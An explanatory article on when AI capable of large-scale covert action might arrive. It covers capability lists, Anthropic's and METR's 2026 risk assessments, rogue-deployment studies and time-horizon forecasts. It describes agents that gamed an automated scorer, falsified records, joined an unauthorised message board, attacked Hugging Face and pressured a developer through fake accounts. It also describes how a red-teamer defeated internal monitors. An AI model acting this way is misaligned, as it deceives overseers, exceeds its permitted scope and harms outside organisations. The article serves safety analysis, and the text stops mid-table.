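# Will AI capable of large-scale covert action be built? The forecasts and how they are judged

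## What capabilities does large-scale covert action require?

Large-scale covert action by artificial intelligence is sustained activity by one or more AI systems that stays hidden from the people responsible for them and is large enough to cause a catastrophe or shift power. It is hypothetical, but many accounts of how AI could cause disaster depend on it. The systems involved are general-purpose models of the kind behind today's chatbots. They run as agents, planning steps towards a goal and carrying them out with tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. The people responsible for a system include the company that trained it, the organisation that runs it and the users who give it work.

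Suppose a software company uses several thousand copies of a model to write its code. Over some months, some of the copies plant weaknesses in that code, tamper with the data the company will use to train its next model, and start more copies on outside computers that nobody monitors. Each step looks like ordinary work. By the time an engineer notices, the company can no longer shut down the outside copies. An operation is covert in this sense if nobody notices it in time to stop it, even if it is discovered later. Covert capability is the ability to carry out harmful action in this way, whether or not the system is inclined to.

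Most research on this subject goes under the heading of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses that term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Loss of control overlaps heavily with covert action, but either can happen without the other. A society could lose control openly, by handing decisions to machines until nobody can follow them, and a covert operation could serve a person, such as an executive who secretly instructs a model to work against the firm that owns it. The capability lists that researchers have drawn up for loss of control still apply to covert action, because the scenarios behind them mostly involve a system that evades its overseers.

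### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Arguments about covert action often merge three questions: whether an AI system could do it, whether it would, and whether its environment would allow it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates these into capability, propensity (how likely a system is to use a capability it has) and deployment environment, and treats all three as necessary for loss of control. Similarly, a bank clerk who knows how to falsify the accounts will do it only if they want to and have access to the ledger.

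An AI system's opportunity depends on how critical the systems it interacts with are, what channels it has for affecting the world, and what its operators permit it to do. An agent that manages cloud computing could start new machines and copy files to them, while a customer service chatbot with the same underlying model could not. Propensity can come from a person who instructs the system to undermine control, or from misalignment, which is a tendency to act against the intentions of developers or users. Training can produce misalignment without anyone meaning it to. A forecast that capable systems will exist by some date does not establish whether they will have the opportunity or the propensity.

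Capability is harder to separate from safeguards and propensity in practice than in theory. According to the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, the minimum capability needed to undermine control depends on the safeguards in place. It therefore rises if oversight improves, and some AI progress could itself strengthen oversight. Propensity also affects how capability is measured. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes sandbagging, in which a model strategically underperforms on a test of its abilities. A low score may therefore reflect sandbagging rather than a lack of ability.

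### The component capabilities

Experts do not agree on exactly which capabilities a system would need, or at what level. The 2026 report lists seven, which it describes as a selection, and the 2025 edition listed ten. These capabilities can be grouped by the role they would play in a hidden operation.

Concealment depends most on situational awareness, a system's ability to access and use information about itself and its circumstances. This includes what kind of system it is, how people can modify it, and whether its current task is real work or a test. Without this awareness, a system cannot know what to hide from. Deception is behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and oversight evasion means avoiding or disabling monitoring. Theory of mind, the ability to infer what people believe and how they will reason, would help a system predict what a reviewer will find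 suspicious.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, divides the relevant capabilities differently. Its list includes opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action. Opaque reasoning is reasoning that overseers cannot read. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. A model that can plan only in text its overseers read would have difficulty planning in secret.

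Covert action also requires the ability to get things done. Agentic capabilities, as the reports use the term, cover acting autonomously, making and executing plans, delegating tasks, using tools, and reaching long-term goals despite obstacles. Persuasion matters because much of the world still depends on people to do things like approve payments and sign contracts. Cyber operations and AI research appear in the 2025 table but not the 2026 one, though the 2026 text still covers both: offensive cyber capabilities could deter attempts to regain control, and automated AI research could speed up the whole scenario. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes both and adds the ability to earn or seize money and computing resources.

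Finally, a system that expects to be discovered would need a way to survive discovery. Researchers call this autonomous replication and adaptation. Uuk and colleagues split it into exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights (the learned numbers that make it up) to an outside server, and adaptation to the new environment. Their list of eight properties also includes self-preservation and goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. Those two look more like propensities than capabilities, and Uuk and colleagues concede that propensities and capabilities are sometimes hard to distinguish.

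### Why the combination matters

None of these abilities is much use alone. An AI that hacks superbly but doesn't know that logs record its commands would probably be caught within a day. An AI that lies fluently but loses track of its plan after an hour could do little that needs hiding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that loss of control would require a system to use several capabilities together, in sequence, over long periods and in real environments. It judged that the systems of early 2026 could not combine capabilities to that degree.

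Large-scale covert action is demanding because one mistake among many actions can expose it. Suppose an operation takes 500 actions, each of which escapes notice with probability *p*, and a single noticed action ends it. If the actions are independent, the whole operation stays hidden with probability *p*^500. That is less than 1% at *p* = 0.99, about 61% at 0.999, and about 95% at 0.9999. A system that almost always fails at such operations could therefore come to succeed at most of them after a small gain in care that few tests would detect. These assumptions are crude, since overseers may dismiss one odd action as a bug or spot a pattern across many actions that each seemed innocent.

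Weakest-link reasoning also has limits, because some capabilities can replace others or produce them. A system that can rewrite the logs has less need to deceive the person who reads them. The 2025 edition of the safety report notes that skill at AI development can enable further capabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) identifies combined expertise in programming, cybersecurity and AI research as a possible route to systems that improve themselves, and adds that better long-term planning would increase the danger. It also compares the problem to playing chess against a superhuman program, where a player can be sure of losing without being able to predict the moves. If that is right, no list of components will be complete. Uuk and colleagues treat their properties as necessary contributors but decline to combine them into one overall estimate, noting that no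 validated model specifies how they fit together. A forecaster who found every property present would therefore still not know that the threshold had been crossed.

### Why the capability has to be general

A good hacking tool could do harm, but it would not be enough for large-scale covert action. In one fictional ending in *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, criminals use unrestricted AI agents to overwhelm retailers, logistics networks and town governments with ransomware. This falls short of covert action by AI because the attacks are in plain view and people direct them.

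A long covert operation is a different sort of task because it keeps running into problems that nobody prepared for. Suppose the tool has broken into a company and is using its servers. An accountant might call about a strange invoice, the cloud provider might change its identity checks, or the company might announce that it will move all its systems to another supplier by the end of the month. None of these is a hacking problem, but mishandling any one of them could expose the operation. An ordinary AI agent that gets stuck can stop and ask its user, but a covert one can't. A human gang directing narrow tools could supply the missing judgement, but then humans would be doing the planning and concealment, so the case would have no bearing on when AI will be capable of them.

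The physicist Anthony Aguirre, whose work Uuk and colleagues review, sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's definition, which pairs advanced capabilities with planning and strategic awareness, covers much the same systems. Such a system could be poor at poetry or folding laundry and still have the abilities that covert action requires. When it might be built depends heavily on whether AI-automated research leads to fully autonomous, general-purpose agents or progress levels off into narrower systems built for particular applications, a question CFG puts at the centre of its scenarios.

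### What forecasters date instead

Almost nobody forecasts covert capability directly, so anyone who wants a date for it has to use a forecast of something else as a proxy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collect eight definitions of advanced AI from forecasting and industry. The definitions range from AI that can do most economically valuable work to AI that transforms the economy, and none mentions concealment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the main gaps in the evidence include a lack of detailed threat modelling and of estimates of uncertainty about how the relevant capabilities will develop.

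The large surveys of AI researchers use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as their milestone, defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older definition, which Sarma and colleagues also record, requires only that machines carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Covert action requires neither the physical work nor the cost advantage included in the stricter definition, so the capability for it could arrive well before HLMI. It could also arrive after HLMI if the overseers have machines of the same quality that are good at catching one another.

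The other milestones come from models of how AI might automate its own development. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines the Automated Coder (AC) as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Code is relatively easy to check, so a system might reach AC while still being bad at dealing with people and easy to monitor. Conversely, a system that still needed human engineers for the hardest problems might already be able to hide its actions in a carelessly run company.

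Roughly, an AI system is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Such a system would work on training and testing its successors, where covert action could do the most damage. However, skill at research does not guarantee skill at concealment, and an earlier system with wide permissions might be capable of large-scale covert action without that level of research skill.

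Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and adapting to new situations. Deception, persuasion and hacking are cognitive tasks, so a TED-AI would have nearly every component on the lists. The arrival of TED-AI is probably the closest we have to a latest plausible date for covert capability against human overseers. It is a less reliable guide if the overseers have comparable AI of their own. Covert capability could also come earlier, since Sarma and colleagues observe that dangerous capabilities may precede artificial general intelligence under any definition.

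They also distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is widely deployed, and when society visibly changes. Economists tend to forecast the last of these dates. The first matters most for covert action, because a model used only inside its developer already has access to code, data and the models being developed to succeed it.

### How to read a timing forecast

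A timing forecast assigns probabilities to a range of dates, though news reports usually reduce it to a single year. The numbers below are invented.

| Period | Chance that the milestone arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 75% |
| 2036–2050 | 10% | 85% |
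| After 2050, or never | 15% | – |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2028. (The five years from 2031 to 2035 also hold 20%, but that averages only 4% a year.) The median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, falls in 2030. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports both figures and defines them this way. They differ because the distribution is lopsided, since the milestone could arrive very late but not earlier than now. In the AI Futures Project's models, growth in computing power and human research labour also slows over time, which stretches the late tail. A forecaster with this table could name 2028 as the most likely year and still see a 70% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of it.

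Many forecasts are also conditional. Since mid-2026, the AI Futures Project has stated its dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. Suppose the table's 55% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 rests on the same assumption. Suppose also that the forecaster sees a 40% chance of a deliberate slowdown, which would reduce the chance of arrival by then to 10%. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 10%, or 37%, and the median moves past 2030, although the forecaster's view of the technology has not changed.

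## How close are today's systems?

Anthropic and METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims, both concluded in 2026 that the AI systems they examined lacked some of the abilities needed for large-scale covert action. That summer, however, AI agents attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests, in one case with hundreds of agents acting together. The agents used several of the abilities needed for covert action, and the incidents made Anthropic less certain of its conclusion.

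### Anthropic's August 2026 assessment

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat stronger model known only as Model 2. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Model 2 therefore works close to the code and data from which Anthropic will build its successors. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company has no current plans to release the model.

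Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. The model could deliberately do poor safety research, or sabotage particular projects. It could plant weaknesses in code or corrupt training data to help a later misaligned model. It could copy itself outside the company, or keep running inside it without permission. It could interfere with other AI developers or with government decisions.

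Anthropic's argument that covert action is unlikely begins with the claim that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The company defines covert capabilities as a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on to evaluate and limit the model's behaviour. Because this definition refers only to Anthropic's own oversight, the claim does not cover every place where such a model might run.

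In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the evidence as showing that the models do badly in tests of four skills: opaque reasoning, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and acting selectively. Each weakness would hamper a hidden operation at a different point. For example, a model that cannot choose when to misbehave will sooner or later do so in front of a monitor.

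Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this first one were false. It has not seen its models pursue a severe hidden aim, but that is reassuring only if they would have trouble hiding one. Its case for monitoring also depends on the first claim. Anthropic reasons that a model would need many attempts to cause catastrophic harm, that many of these would happen where the company monitors, and that at least one would attract attention, so staff could step in. As with the 500-action operation described earlier, making each attempt slightly harder to detect could greatly reduce the chance that overseers notice any of them.

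Anthropic lists four ways in which it could be wrong:

- Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- The relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.
- Models might recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

The possibility of sudden change is a particular problem for forecasters, because even an accurate assessment of today's model might be a poor guide to the next one.

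Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February opened its case differently, with expectations drawn from earlier models and from training incentives. The company then rated the risk from misalignment as very low. In August it raised the rating to low, and SiliconANGLE reports that it attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. On Mowshowitz's reading, the individual claims still added up to a very low risk, and Anthropic chose the higher rating because its uncertainty had grown. The change therefore does not measure a rise in covert capability. The rating also covers overall risk, which depends on what the models can do, what they are inclined to do, and how well the company could stop them.

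### Outside reviews of Anthropic's case

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A review on these terms can check whether Anthropic's reasoning is coherent, but establishing whether the models are as bad at concealment as Anthropic believes would take separate evidence about the models.

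METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but thought several of the subclaims supporting that conclusion were weak without more analysis and experiments. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident, a public record that Model 2 lacks.

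In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

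### Rogue deployments at four companies

METR had much better access for a pilot study that it ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026 and reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write out as they work). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.

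METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and how well such a deployment would withstand security and monitoring. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which correspond roughly to the capability, propensity and opportunity described above. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

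A small rogue deployment is far from large-scale covert action. In the earlier software company example, starting a few copies on an unmonitored computer would be a small rogue deployment. Keeping thousands running for months, while engineers install updates, audit accounts and investigate odd bills, would require the robustness that METR found missing. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

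An experiment at Anthropic helps explain what limited the agents. A METR researcher spent weeks at the company with access to its internal systems, playing the part of a misbehaving model to test the software that monitors its agents. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A model's written reasoning is the equivalent of those notes, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. This protection would weaken if models learned to plan well without writing the plan down, or if companies stopped reading what models write.

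METR itself describes weaknesses in the pilot. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, and companies could redact or anonymise what they had shared. They had no right to approve the final report, but METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. It acknowledges that the need for good working relationships influenced these decisions. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the findings describe the industry's agents in general and cannot show which company was most exposed.

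### The Hugging Face attack

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a cybersecurity test that launched tens of thousands of agents. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation on breaking into a piece of software. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them began to look for ways to cheat and discovered one another in the process.

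Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents joined an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 of them were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models.

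The agents seem to have wanted only a passing score on tasks that they could not complete, and most of their joint projects were attempts to fool or tamper with the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and joined it anyway. The attack was also unnecessary, because the agents had found a general way to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board. They assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, but as far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

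Much of this could be discovered afterwards. The investigators had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and Hugging Face's forensic team reconstructed about 17,600 attack actions from its logs. But the investigators' data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified parts of the record. Every case that METR saw was small in scale, but the 7% figure excludes any falsification that both the investigators and their AI assistants missed.

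### What the attack showed about capability

The clearest evidence is of the agents' ability to get things done. They planned, divided the work and delegated it. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. The group developed conventions for pausing and vetoing work. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to produce information for the others, and the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. The attack also demonstrated offensive cyber capability against a real company.

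The agents were much less impressive at concealment. They set out their plans in messages and written reasoning that investigators could later read. They falsified records to satisfy an automated scorer, which is much easier than deceiving a security team that suspects an intrusion. Their preparations were covert in the sense used here, because nobody stopped them between the first message on 8 July and the start of the attack on 11 July, but gaps in oversight contributed to this at least as much as any skill at hiding.

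They worked out a good deal about the test but spent most of their collective effort trying to get round a check that apparently did not exist. An operation that depended on predicting what human overseers would notice would fail if it involved many mistakes that large.

The attack is also weak evidence about how long AI agents could sustain such an operation. It lasted days and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. The agents were pursuing a test score, and success would not have given them money or computing power to continue. A later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was outside the scope of METR's investigation. The attack nevertheless surprised Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who called it a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence).

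### Why a clean test result is weak evidence

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities, and tests then find no sign of them. If the tests would detect such capabilities 90% of the time and never raise false alarms, the probability falls to about 2%. If they would detect them only 30% of the time, it falls to about 15%. This detection rate is likely to fall as covert capability grows, so the tests would be least informative about the most dangerous models.

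Tests can miss abilities by failing to draw them out, which researchers call under-elicitation. A model may need better tools, more time or different instructions to show what it can do. It may also need to work with other agents. Testing one agent at a time would have missed what the Hugging Face attackers achieved together.

Tests can also be too easy to reveal a model's limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR still believed that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions and, on a more open-ended research task, choose poorly which information to prioritise. The same lapses would harm a long covert operation, but a few observed mistakes are weak evidence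 of an upper limit. Anthropic has a similar difficulty with Model 2. It was less confident than in earlier reports in its assessment of how much its models speed up research, because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios).

A short test can miss infrequent behaviour. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Anthropic's Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise with the internet deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. At a rate of 9 in 43, a tester who stopped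 after five runs would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions of this kind.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Improved training could explain it, but so could greater awareness of being evaluated, in which case the good behaviour might not last outside tests. Counting bad runs cannot show which explanation is right, because there would be fewer of them in either case.

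Mowshowitz applies this objection to Anthropic's central claim. The evidence that covert capabilities are weak comes from evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities might be able to tell when it is being evaluated. Anthropic says this awareness only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz expects it to undermine them much more if a model is dangerously misaligned, but he still thinks Anthropic's claim is probably true for now.

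Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would distort the results further. It is not easy to do well, because a model would have to recognise the test, make believable mistakes, keep them consistent across many runs, and leave the plan out of its written reasoning. Evidence that models are bad at keeping things out of their reasoning therefore also suggests that they would be bad at sandbagging. But that evidence comes from tests too, which a skilled sandbagger could fail on purpose. Mowshowitz thinks conscious sandbagging would probably be discovered over time. A model that merely lacked motivation for certain work could underperform for longer, because there would be no plan for a monitor to find.

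Some evidence avoids this circle because it does not depend on a model's cooperation. In METR's experiment inside Anthropic, a person played the model's part, so no model could hold back. Logs of what agents have done are also useful, provided that someone reads them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

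Anthropic found three of these incidents in July, when it searched about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a fourth, from January, which came to light only in August while staff were assembling transcripts for METR. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found no other cases of similar or worse severity, which is evidence that such incidents were rare. However, Anthropic's case assumes that it would notice if its models were misbehaving seriously, and the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. A model would not have needed any skill at concealment to go unnoticed for that long. Mowshowitz raises a similar objection about the first three incidents, which Anthropic noticed only in a retrospective review prompted by the events at OpenAI.

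The summer's incidents also offer some support, by analogy, for Anthropic's view of its models' limits. The Hugging Face agents had a reason to hide their cheating, put a great deal of effort into it, and still left tens of thousands of messages behind. Nobody had set this up as a test of concealment, so it is hard to explain as a performance for evaluators. But the known incidents are a biased sample, because they exclude any operation that agents hid well. That also makes it hard to decide when a hidden capability has arrived. As of late 2026, covert capability may be closer than the published assessments suggest, particularly since the most detailed of them covers only models that existed by mid-July.

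## What do trends in AI capability predict?

To predict when AI will gain an ability, forecasters need a measure that covers many generations of models and an estimate of how fast it is rising. They most often use the time horizon, which is the time a skilled human would need for the longest tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's measurements of the time horizon have risen steadily enough to extrapolate to a date. However, they come from software tasks that a computer can score, and covert action would be a very different sort of work.

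### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks for METR. The shortest, such as picking out a shell script from four file names, take a software developer a few seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

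METR paid people skilled in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and timed them. A task's length, *t*, is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks without human timings. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure.

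Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. METR chooses the values that best match the model's results. If *h* is 60 minutes and *β* is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so the 80% figure is not an independent measurement.

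Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date, *d*, and fits a straight line:

ln *h* = *a* + *b* × *d*

A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, with a doubling time of ln 2 / *b*. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any particular model's horizon, because an unusually hard set of tasks would lower every model's score together.

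Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, explained in a January 2026 note for METR that the horizon is the amount of continuous human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. People often misread it as the length of time an AI can work unattended, but the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. Repetition doesn't make a task longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because separate workers could split them up. A covert operation made of many small, unrelated thefts might therefore need a shorter horizon than its duration suggests, though an operation in which each step depends on what happened weeks earlier would need a long one.

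### The trend since 2025

METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. On the new tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, get 129 days from METR's data since 2023. Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the change of tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

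Horizons then grew too long for the new suite to measure well. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Anthropic released that model only two and a half months after one with a horizon of about five hours. In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and Tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first* reports a result of at least 16 hours.

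METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

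| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | – | Kwa and colleagues |
| o3 | 1 hour 50 minutes | – | Kwa and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | Tokenfeed |
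| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | – | Faisal |

A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold, so forecasts depend heavily on whether the faster rate will last. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an essay written when Grok 4 and GPT-5 were new, attributes the acceleration to a change in training. AI companies had begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises problems whose answers a computer can check. It suggests that once this spending had caught up with spending on the earlier stage of training, growth could return to the old rate, and the acceleration would have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. The November figure is evidence against an early return to the old rate, although a one-time gain could be taking longer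 than the essay supposed. If growth is faster because AI is contributing to AI research, it could speed up further.

### Why the older tasks stop being informative

METR warns on its measurements page that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite of 228 tasks. The tasks are too easy to show a strong model's limits, as in METR's tests of Mythos 5, described earlier.

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's 50% horizon to estimate it. A model with a 20-minute horizon succeeds at many tasks and fails at many others, which fixes the curve's position fairly well. For a model with a horizon near 16 hours, the curve crosses 50% near the longest tasks in the data. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for only five of those. A model's results on a handful of tasks, most with guessed lengths, can therefore move the estimate by many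 hours.

This widens the intervals. The one for Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, spans about 2.7 doublings, or 11 months of progress at the four-month rate. The November suite extends the range of task lengths, but the lengths of its longest tasks are also estimated. Estimates are hard to avoid, because timing several experts on a month-long task would take several months of skilled labour for one data point.

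### Working an extrapolation

If the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed rate, the number of doublings needed to reach a target is log₂(target / current horizon). From a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, reaching a working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the horizon gets there in 13.5 months, in spring 2027. If each takes seven months, it gets there in nearly two years, in early 2028. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours from the same starting point takes 7 doublings.

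The November result allows a rough check. The calculation in the lower rows uses a 40-hour working week and counts from the month of publication. The model came out earlier than that, so the dates are slightly late.

| Starting point | Target | Doublings | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 167 hours | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
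| 16 hours, March 2026 | 2,000 hours | 7.0 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 167 hours | 2.1 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 2,000 hours | 5.6 | Autumn 2028 | Early 2030 |

The two starting points give similar dates, so eight months of further progress have changed the extrapolation little. These dates are much earlier than the original forecast by Kwa and colleagues, who used the trend since 2019 to predict a one-month horizon around mid-2029. They noted, though, that the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 pointed to 2027 or even late 2026.

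Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon partly because new employees take about that long to learn about a company and start to be useful. An AI with that horizon might be able to acquire similar knowledge of a company. They could not rule out that such a system would be capable of catastrophic harm, even at 50% reliability. But they called their projection naive, and attributed most of their uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to the difference between test tasks and real ones. The narrow range of dates produced by a fitted line does not include either source of uncertainty.

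### What the horizon implies about reliability

METR reports time horizons at a 50% success rate because that rate is the easiest to estimate. A system planning a hidden operation would need to know which tasks it could complete with 99% reliability. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could badly distort the result.

The philosopher Toby Ord offers a way to estimate them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Success then declines in the same way as a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

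*P*(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. If its 50% horizon is *h*, the task length it can complete with probability *q* is *h* × ln *q* / ln 0.5. For a 16-hour horizon, the formula gives these task lengths:

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Task length |
|---|---|---|
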